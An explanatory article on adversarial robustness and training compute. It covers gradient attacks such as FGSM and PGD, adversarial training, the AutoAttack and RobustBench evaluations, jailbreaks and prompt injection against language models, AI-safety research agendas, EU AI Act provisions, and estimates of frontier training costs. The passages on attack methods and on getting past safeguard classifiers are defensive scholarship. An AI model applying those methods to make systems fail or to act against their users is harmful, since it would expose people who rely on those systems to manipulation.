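# Adversarial robustness and training cost as research priorities in machine learning

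## Adversarial attacks and training cost in basic terms

Adversarial robustness, in machine learning, is how well a model keeps working on inputs that an attacker has chosen to make it fail. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train the model. Researchers treat weak robustness and rising training cost as obstacles to trustworthy AI. A model that an attacker can cause to fail at will is poorly suited to use in a car or a bank. And if only a few companies can afford to build a model, few other people can find out how it fails.

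A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". During training, a computer runs examples through the network, expresses how wrong each answer is as a number called the loss, and computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this process many thousands of times. Attackers also use a gradient, but they compute it with respect to the input and change the input slightly to raise the loss, leaving the weights fixed.

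### Tiny changes that flip an answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could change a classifier's answer by altering an image in ways people can hardly see. They searched for the smallest change that would make the classifier give a picture a label of their choice, while keeping every pixel value within its valid range. They altered randomly chosen pictures that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, had classified correctly, and the network then labelled every one of them "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. They used the name "adversarial examples" for such inputs, which someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets them wrong.

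Random noise is far less harmful than adversarial changes. In tests on handwritten digits, about half the images were still classified correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. Digits altered to fool one small network also fooled a second, separately trained one 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise never did. An attacker who cannot see inside a model can therefore build the attack on a substitute and hope that it transfers.

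*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that tiny changes to an input can fool a model because their effects add up. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of $n$ input values by a weight and summing the results. If an attacker shifts every input value by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights, ignoring sign. With ten times as many pixels, the score changes ten times as much, even though no single pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$. Random noise lacks this effect because the changes it makes to the score mostly cancel out.

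That argument led them to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes very little computation. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, then moves every pixel up or down by $\varepsilon$, whichever raises the loss. In their best-known demonstration, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a network classifies a picture of a panda as a gibbon after each pixel changes by about the smallest brightness step the file can store.

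Goodfellow and colleagues also tried training a network on attacked digits as a defense, making new ones as the network changed. Its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error rate on unaltered digits also fell slightly, though this improvement did not carry over to harder images. When the network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

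Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula. For a training set of $k$ examples it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $\theta$ is the full set of weights, which the defender controls.
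- $x_i$ is the input in example number $i$, such as an image, and $y_i$ is its correct label.
- $\frac{1}{k}\sum$ is the average over all $k$ examples.
- $\delta_i$ is the change that the attacker adds to that input.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make.
- $L$ is the loss.

For each example, the attacker looks for the permitted change that causes the largest loss, which is the inner maximum in the formula. The defender then looks for the weights that minimize the average of those worst-case losses. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the inner maximum.

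The perturbation budget sets the size of $\mathcal{S}$. It is the largest change the attacker may make, usually 8/255 of the brightness range for each pixel value in small colour images. The budget is part of a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, may change and wants. In the standard image setting, the attacker knows everything about the network, may change every pixel value within the budget, and wants the network to give any wrong label.

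Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the input in small steps to raise the loss and stays within the budget. In the notation that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use, lightly simplified, one step is

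$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{t-1},\, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are a single input and its label, $t$ counts the steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient of the loss at the current attacked input is $\nabla_{\delta} L$, and "sign" keeps only its direction, +1 or −1, for each pixel. The projection, $\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}$, moves any entry outside the budget back to the budget's edge. The starting point, $\delta^{0}$, is a random change within the budget.

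A two-pixel image is enough to work through one step by hand. Let the brightness levels be (100, 88) on the scale from 0 to 255, and let a toy classifier compute $z = x_1 - x_2$, labeling the image "cat" when $z$ is positive and "dog" otherwise. The correct label is "cat", and $z$ is 12. The loss for that label is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, which grows as $z$ falls. The budget is 8 levels and the step size is 2. If the random start is $\delta^{0} = (-7, 3)$, the attacked image is (93, 91), where $z$ is 2 and the label is still "cat".

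1. Take the gradient at that point. One more level of brightness in the first pixel changes the loss at a rate of about −0.12, and in the second pixel about +0.12, so the signs are (−1, +1).
2. Move by the step size in those directions: (−7, 3) + 2 × (−1, +1) = (−9, 5).
3. Project. The first entry exceeds the budget of 8, so it goes back to −8, which gives $\delta^{1} = (-8, 5)$.
4. The attacked image is now (92, 93) and $z$ is −1. The label has flipped to "dog", and the loss has risen from 0.13 to 1.31.

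Two more steps move the change to (−8, 8), the corner of the permitted square, and further steps leave it there. For a model this simple, the fast gradient sign method with the full budget would have reached that corner in one step. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction from point to point, so a single large step can produce an input that doesn't fool the model. PGD therefore takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

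For every batch of training examples, adversarial training runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked inputs instead of the originals. A theorem from optimisation justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the attacker finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for neural networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged, so their case for the method rests on experiments. They attacked a handful of images from 100,000 random starting points each and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack using gradients alone would do much better than PGD. When they trained against the one-step attack at large budgets, the network learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to PGD.

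On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck", their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly.

### How researchers measure robustness

Those percentages measure either clean accuracy or robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of inputs on which no permitted change causes an error. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that computing this exactly is intractable in general, even for networks with a single layer. Because a different attack might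 succeed where the tested one failed, any robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes a weak defence look strong. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no attack can succeed on a given input, but this bound is often well below the true figure.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) re-tested more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. For 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. One cause of the overestimates was badly chosen step sizes. Another was that when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD no gradient to follow. Dividing such a network's output scores by a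 constant changes none of its decisions, but in one case it made the attack work again.

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has since become the standard test of robust image classifiers. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model without using gradients, so it can succeed against a defence that has only made gradients useless. Each attack runs on the inputs for which the earlier attacks failed, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and did not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

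RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on this test. Croce and colleagues fix the budget (8/255 for CIFAR-10, 4/255 for the larger ImageNet photographs), run AutoAttack themselves, and lower a model's recorded accuracy if anyone finds a better attack. They exclude some kinds of model, such as those with randomized outputs or no usable gradient, because these designs often block standard attacks without adding much robustness. They also concede that resistance to small pixel changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the ordinary sense.

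In April 2026, the lowest entry in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table was an ordinary network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. A model from Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%, close to the figure they had reported themselves, which suggests they tested it well. The top entry, from Bartoldson and colleagues, had 93.68% and 73.71%. It was trained using 300 million synthetic images, which were produced by a generative model. The runner-up scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its particular defence reduced that to 73.10%.

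The leaderboard ranks robust models but offers very little to compare them with, which matters when discussing trade-offs. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds ordinary models as a reference and finds that recent robust models have come closer to the clean accuracy of ordinary models, but that a substantial gap remains, especially on harder datasets.

### The same weakness in language models

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are pieces of roughly a word or less, and produces more text. Adversarial examples for language models take two main forms. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that gets the model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, usually to make the model act against its user. Prompt injection becomes more serious as models gain the ability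 to send messages, run programs or spend money.

Adversarial attacks are harder to define for text than for images. There is no agreed perturbation budget, since an attacker may write anything, and there is often no single correct label, so someone has to judge whether an answer was harmful. Evaluators therefore usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which an attack achieves its aim. A low rate can still leave a substantial risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 63% of the time.

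Developers can also use a safeguard classifier, a second model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. Image researchers rarely rely on this defence. It avoids retraining the main model, but attackers can target the classifier too. Results on small images do not transfer directly to this setting, but Bartoldson and colleagues still find the slow progress on CIFAR-10 worrying for large general-purpose models, because researchers have not solved even this simpler problem.

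### How to count training compute

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, in practice a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs that go into training a model. For language models there is a rule of thumb, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived as follows. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOPs. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, costs about twice as much, another 4. Hence

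$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

where $C$ is training compute, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.

The smallest model in *LLaMA* (2023), a family of language models designed to perform well at modest sizes by training on more text, has 6.7 billion parameters. For a model of that size trained on 1 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 6.7 × 10⁹ × 10¹² ≈ 4 × 10²² FLOPs. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 465 days.

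The same arithmetic fits an example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens using 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs, which is about six times the product of the parameter and token counts.

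Kaplan and colleagues' rule omits the work of relating each token to the others in its context. This work is small when the context is short compared with the width of the network. By their full formula, for a network 4,096 units wide, it is about 2% of the forward pass's main term with 1,024 tokens of context, but twice the main term with 100,000. Researchers still use the factor of 6, and some add the missing terms, as *ScAn-Bench* (2026) does. The rule also excludes failed runs and preliminary experiments.

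Inference compute is the number of FLOPs a trained model uses to produce an answer. Unlike training, inference requires only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, or about 13 billion per token for the example above. A safeguard classifier adds its own forward pass to every exchange it screens.

Developers accept large training bills because the returns are fairly predictable. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts performance from model size, data or compute. In the one that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, provided there is enough data. This steady improvement gives developers a strong reason to keep building larger models, which leads to frontier models, those among the most capable or most compute-intensive at their release.

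### Why the two problems belong together

Adversarial training, the main defence, makes training much more expensive. Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network before the weights are updated. With the usual ten steps, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an adversarial training step costs nine times as much as a regular one. The network may also have to be bigger. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks which learned well from ordinary images could collapse when trained against PGD and assign the same label to every image. The extra computation, and the larger network if one is needed, add to training costs that were already rising.

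Robustness and training cost are also connected because checking a defence can require both access to the model and another training run. Outsiders could get hold of models, compute gradients and attack them, which is how the field learned that most published robustness claims were too high. RobustBench assumes this full access throughout. An outsider who can only send inputs to a company's model and read the replies has to rely on a much weaker test. Publishing the weights solves the access problem, but measuring what a defence contributed still takes a second training run without it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) notes that even developers can typically afford to train their largest models only once. A university group can repeat a CIFAR-10 experiment from an early robustness paper with and without the defence, but hardly anyone outside the company that built a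 frontier model could pay for the same comparison on that model.

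## How research agendas, laws and surveys rank the two problems

Safety researchers have listed adversarial robustness among their priorities for years, mainly because attackers keep succeeding. Their agendas include training cost mostly as background. Language-processing researchers were the first to argue that training cost was a problem, because they worried about energy use and about who could still afford to do research.

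Almost all of these documents list topics without ranking them by importance. A topic's place on a list may reflect its urgency or simply the interests of the drafters, so the stated reasons are more informative than the headings.

### Why safety agendas ask for robust models

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues looked for problems that more capable models would probably make worse, or that would get harder within the decade. Robustness is one of their four areas. They argue that adversarial robustness matters because security systems may use neural networks to detect intruders or malware, and these systems fail if the intruders or malware can change their behaviour to avoid detection. They also argue that defences were not keeping pace with attacks.

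"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" argues that safety work should start early, citing an estimate from a report for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of the most critical decisions for a system's safety are made early in its development. The estimate is an odd choice of evidence, because the paper also argues that safety methods from older kinds of engineering will not work for machine learning. Its stronger argument is that companies under competitive pressure cut corners, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people.

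Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, wrote up a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They value safety research mainly because people will not adopt systems they cannot trust. They call adversarial training the principal technique for resisting malicious users, but say that attackers still routinely succeed. They also warn that when a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can retrain the model as well as send it inputs, and that a few dozen training steps on harmful data could often undo the best protections of the time.

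Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote the next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Its contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They gave adversarial robustness its own section and described adversarial training as "a standard but flawed defense". They cited a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI systems in commercial use, but also credited developers with making attacks far more laborious.

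According to the 2026 edition of the agenda, secure frontier models may need both new algorithms and more scaling, so robustness may depend partly on more computation. The edition also adds a fourth pillar, societal resilience, because attempts to prevent harm had shown gaps. This is a partial retreat from prevention, because if some attacks will always get through, part of the effort has to go into coping with them.

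Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make no policy recommendations in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so their priorities are implicit. They find that the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but is still relatively high. They also explain that adversarial training has limits with language models because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so a new kind of attack tends to work until they have seen it. They discuss layering several safeguards as a remedy, but warn that stronger safeguards may make a system less useful and that filters need extra computation.

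The same report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, a figure that has been rising quickly. It presents this cost as a fact about the industry, not as a risk. The 2025 edition also covered environmental impacts, but the 2026 edition left them out to focus on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The omission reflects the report's scope and is not evidence that the impacts are small.

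In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues set out a taxonomy of attacks and defences for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They justify the work by arguing that failures become more likely as models are exposed to hostile inputs, and more serious as models are used for more important tasks. Their examples include altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, and stop signs misclassified as speed limit signs.

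They are also the most open about the drawbacks of robustness, and of these documents, theirs comes closest to treating robustness and cost as a single problem. They describe the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent, and say that organisations may have to decide which to favour. They also say that adversarial training may become prohibitively expensive for models that take several kinds of input, such as images and text, as the number of combinations grows. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run, can leave the model easier to attack.

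Agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them share contributors. Song and colleagues built on the first *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, and Bengio helped to lead both Singapore efforts. Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, helped to write all three of the recent international documents. The NIST taxonomy and the 2021 agenda, however, come from different groups and reach a similar view of the defences. Together, the documents show that experts regard robustness as unsolved, but not that an extra dollar is better spent on it than on, for example, monitoring.

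### Adversarial examples in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires "high-risk" systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their life. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, education and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's summary of the article, the instructions for use must also state a system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

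Article 15(5) requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, or "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The same requirement covers tampering with training data and attacks on confidentiality.

The EU AI Act covers what researchers call adversarial robustness under cybersecurity, while its robustness requirement concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues compared these provisions with the technical literature and found shortcomings in the provisions. They read both terms as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, whether or not the disruption is deliberate.

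The larger difficulty is the word "appropriate", because Article 15 sets no perturbation budget, specifies no attack and gives no minimum robust accuracy. A provider whose classifier keeps 70% robust accuracy under AutoAttack cannot tell from the law whether that is enough. Technical standards and benchmarks will have to define what is enough, and Nolte and colleagues wrote their analysis partly to help the people drafting them.

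No provider has yet had to comply with the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists directly, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

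### The case for judging efficiency beside accuracy

The argument about cost took shape in 2019. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), trained several well-known language-processing models for up to a day each and sampled how much power the hardware drew. They then scaled up to the full training times that the models' developers had published. Their formula for the energy used, in kilowatt-hours, was

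$$p = \frac{1.58\; t\,(p_c + p_r + g\,p_g)}{1000}$$

Here $t$ is the training time in hours, $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the average power in watts that the main processors and the memory draw, $g$ is the number of graphics processors (GPUs), and $p_g$ is the power each GPU draws. The factor 1.58 accounts for the average overhead of a data centre, such as cooling. Multiplying the result by 0.954, an average for the American grid, gives pounds of carbon dioxide.

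Training BERT, an influential language model from Google, drew about 12 kilowatts for 79 hours. Including data-center overhead, it used roughly 1,500 kilowatt-hours and emitted 1,400 pounds of carbon dioxide, which "Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" compares to a flight across the United States.

The estimate that made Strubell and colleagues' paper famous was that one automated search for a better network design had emitted about 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, nearly five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car. Patterson and colleagues, in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), drew on Google's own information about the search and found the figure about 88 times too high. The search had used a small stand-in model and more efficient hardware than Strubell and colleagues had assumed.

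A less famous result in the same paper matters more for research policy. Strubell and colleagues went through the records of one of their own projects. Training the final model once took about 120 GPU-hours, which would have cost $52 to $175 to rent. The whole project took 4,789 training jobs and about 240,000 GPU-hours, about 2,000 times as many, which would have cost $103,000 to $350,000. Strubell and colleagues asked researchers to report training time and how much tuning a model needs, and they wanted governments to fund shared computing for academics.

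Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, in *Green AI* (2019), looked at what the field rewarded. They sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences. Between 75% and 90% of the papers, depending on the conference, aimed at better accuracy, and far fewer claimed an improvement in efficiency. They summarised the cost of producing a result $R$ as

$$\mathrm{Cost}(R) \propto E \cdot D \cdot H$$

where $E$ is the cost of running the model on one example, $D$ is the size of the training set and $H$ is the number of experiments needed to tune the model. They proposed that authors report the total number of floating-point operations and that reviewers count efficiency as a contribution beside accuracy. Their reasons were the environment and inclusion, since a student with a laptop cannot compete on accuracy alone. They did not want expensive research to stop.

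This standard puts robust models at a disadvantage. Adversarial training raises $E$ because every training step includes an attack, and the synthetic images behind the best CIFAR-10 defence raise $D$. A reviewer who weighs clean accuracy against computation would reject almost every robust model. Efficiency is a fair criterion here only if reviewers also count robust accuracy, which is rather different from what *Green AI* proposed.

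### Compute as a legal marker of risk

Article 51 of the AI Act uses training compute to classify general-purpose models, which can carry out many different kinds of task. If the total computation used to train a model exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOPs, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and treats it as posing systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold.

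By the rule of thumb $C \approx 6ND$, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the EU AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations after about 17 trillion training tokens. The small model in the Commission's guidelines uses about 1/130 of that compute.

Because of the presumption, a developer that carries out an expensive training run has a legal duty to look for attacks that work on the model. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and to protect it with adequate cybersecurity.

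Compute is a convenient marker because a developer can estimate it before training ends, when there is no finished model to test. But it is imperfect and probably getting worse. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) finds that recent gains have come increasingly from work after the initial training and from extra computation when the model answers. Computation spent on answering users does not count towards a training total, so a model below the threshold may perform like one above it. The Commission can change the threshold, which helps, but no compute threshold measures robustness, and a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOPs may be just as easy to jailbreak as a larger one.

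### What firms and researchers report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations. Those at 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Interviewees worried most about data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data, rather than the altered images that dominated research.

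Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues ran a larger and newer survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), with 139 practitioners. Organisations had more defences if they had encountered threats or expected to become a target. This helps explain why most of the 28 organisations in the earlier survey were unprepared, since a firm that has never seen an attack on its models may have sensible reasons to spend its security budget elsewhere.

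Survey evidence on computation appears to conflict. *"The Main Resource is the Human"* (2023), by Musser, Gelles and colleagues, reports a survey of more than 400 AI researchers by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Most respondents did not see compute as their main constraint and tended to put talent first. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), asked 50 academics at 35 institutions what hardware they had. About two-thirds rated their satisfaction with it at 3 or less out of 5, and only about one in ten could use the H100, then one of the most powerful chips on the market.

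The two surveys asked different questions, so both results can be true. Researchers choose projects that fit their hardware. Someone who gave up on training large models years ago may truthfully answer that their next project needs a good colleague more than another GPU. A survey of what limits people's current work will miss the work they never considered. The CSET answers are also several years old, and the largest training runs have grown much larger since then.

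Khandelwal and colleagues found that academics can do more than they often assume. The developers of Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, trained it on 64 GPUs in 3 days, or 192 GPU-days. With careful settings, the same training would take 18 days on 4 GPUs, or 72 GPU-days. Pythia-1B was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. But at the same speed, those 4 GPUs would need more than 270 years to reach the Act's threshold.

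### The dispute over small perturbations

Some critics of robustness research helped to create the field. Ian Goodfellow, who introduced the fast gradient sign method, co-wrote *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) with Justin Gilmer and others. The paper argues that work on defences had mostly studied toy games with no connection to a specific security problem. The usual rules let an attacker change every pixel slightly but forbid any visible change. Real attackers seldom face such a rule, since someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over.

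Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made the complaint with evidence from industry in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022). One of their cases, which Vassilev and colleagues retell, concerns a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. Of the 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, 100 were adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

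The other real attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe in detail are just as simple, and don't resemble the swerving cars and misread signs at the start of their taxonomy. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Prosecutors said that a New Jersey man later used wigs to get past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

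The phishing case is limited as evidence, though, because it covers only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. Pages it confidently classified as legitimate would not have been in the sample, and optimised attacks are designed to produce that result. The case shows that crude attacks are common, but it does not rule out sophisticated ones.

Defenders of research on small perturbations have other replies. Vassilev and colleagues justify studying attacks with full access to the model as a worst-case test, and note that attackers without such access can often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Simple attacks may also be common because they still work. If cropping and blurring stopped working, attackers would have a reason to try something harder. An image that looks the same to a person should also get the same label, whoever changed it. A classifier that fails this test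 has learned something other than what its builders intended.

Hendrycks and colleagues took a middle position, accepting that simplified problems help a field to progress but warning against concentrating on any single one. Malware does not need to look like a harmless program to succeed, and someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the image. They suggested studying visible changes, attacks that the defender has not seen before, and attackers who can send only a limited number of queries. Their position seems the most sensible reading of the evidence. The small-perturbation problem deserves some priority as a scientific test, but much less as a model of what criminals do. Even as a test it has limits, since some images altered within the standard perturbation budget no longer clearly match their labels.

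Nicholas Carlini, an author of the 2021 agenda, wrote *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) with Rando, Zhang and Tramèr. The paper argues that a decade of work made slow progress even on small perturbations, and that the problems researchers now study in language models are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. Jailbreaks lack the fixed perturbation limit and single correct label that make attacks on image classifiers easy to score. The paper warns that another decade could pass without meaningful progress.

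Their warning strengthens the case for keeping the old problem, which at least has a score that everyone can check. It also raises doubts about agendas that list "more robust" language models as a goal without defining success. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, a prompt exists that will trigger it. If so, success cannot be defined as preventing every attack. They still see value in testing models before release, because blocking the easier attacks can leave only those that take more work than most attackers will put in.

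## Estimates of what it costs to train a leading model

Companies that build frontier models seldom publish what the training cost. Outsiders produce most public figures by estimating how many chips a company used, for how long and at what price. The result depends heavily on what the estimator counts. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a single paper gives figures of $40 million, $90 million and $800 million, which are compatible because they count different things.

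*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of training 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at the time. Most of the team worked at Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on what goes into AI systems, and two were at Stanford.

### Pricing a training run step by step

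The basic unit is the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour. The method estimates the cost of a training run as the value its chips lose during the run plus the cost of electricity.

1. Count the chip-hours. If the developer has not published them, divide the training compute by the speed at which the chips really worked.
2. Price each chip together with its share of the equipment around it. The rest of the server multiplies the chip's price by about 1.64 on average. Networking between servers adds another 23%, because it takes about 19% of a cluster's total cost and 1/0.81 is 1.23.
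3. Reduce that price for age. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so the method takes about 28% off an older chip's value each year.
4. Charge the run for the further value the chips lose during training.
5. Add the energy: the hardware's rated power, times the fraction it draws in practice (about 75% for GPUs), times an overhead for cooling and power distribution, times the chip-hours, times the price of electricity.

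Steps 2 to 4 come down to one formula:

$$\text{hardware cost} \approx P\,e^{-\lambda a}\cdot \lambda \cdot \frac{H}{8760}, \qquad \lambda = 0.14\,\ln 10 \approx 0.32$$

Here $P$ is the purchase price per chip, including its share of servers and networking, $a$ is the hardware's age in years when training starts, $H$ is the number of chip-hours, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and the constant $\lambda$ is the depreciation rate. The formula approximates the loss of value during the run as linear, which is accurate enough for runs of a few months.

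BLOOM is a good worked example because its developers published so much about it. An international group of researchers trained this open language model, which has 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer in 2022. Training took 1,161,261 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips.

- An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020. Its server factor is 1.66, so with networking the price per chip is 15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23, or about $30,600.
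- The hardware was about 1.6 years old when training began, which leaves 60% of the price, or $18,400.
- The chip-hours amount to 133 years of work by a single chip. At 32% of $18,400 for each of those years, the hardware cost is about $790,000.
- For energy, assume 0.8 kilowatts per chip, a 25% overhead and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The run then uses about 870,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost $70,000.

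The total is about $860,000, in line with the $0.8 to $0.9 million that Cottier and colleagues report. They estimate that renting the same chips would have cost about $2 million. They also estimate the run's actual cost from the €3 million grant that covered the whole project. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests it cost about $1.2 million.

Cottier and colleagues could make only one other check of this kind. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The depreciation method gives $700,000 and rental prices give $1.5 million. The preferred method was therefore too low both times, although two models are too few for a strong test. For a model trained on GPUs, they think the true cost could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, so GPT-4, estimated at $40 million, could have cost between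 $12 million and $160 million.

### Growth of 2.4 times a year

The growth rate is more reliable than any single cost, because an error that affects every model equally does not change it. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), their summary of an earlier version, covers 45 models and gives the same rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1.

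Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year (2.6 in the earlier version). Cloud companies add a margin, and most leading developers own their chips or negotiate private deals, so public rental prices overstate what they pay. The growth estimate depends more on which models are included. Google makes its own chips, called TPUs, and does not sell them, so outsiders have to guess what they cost. When models trained on TPUs are excluded, costs grew by a factor of about 3 a year.

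The team also estimated the cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, from the first experiments to publication. They multiplied the compute of the final run by 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2, to cover experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, then added pay for research staff. Chips and other hardware made up 47–64% of the total, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. Excluding company shares from staff pay reduced the staff portion to 19–33%.

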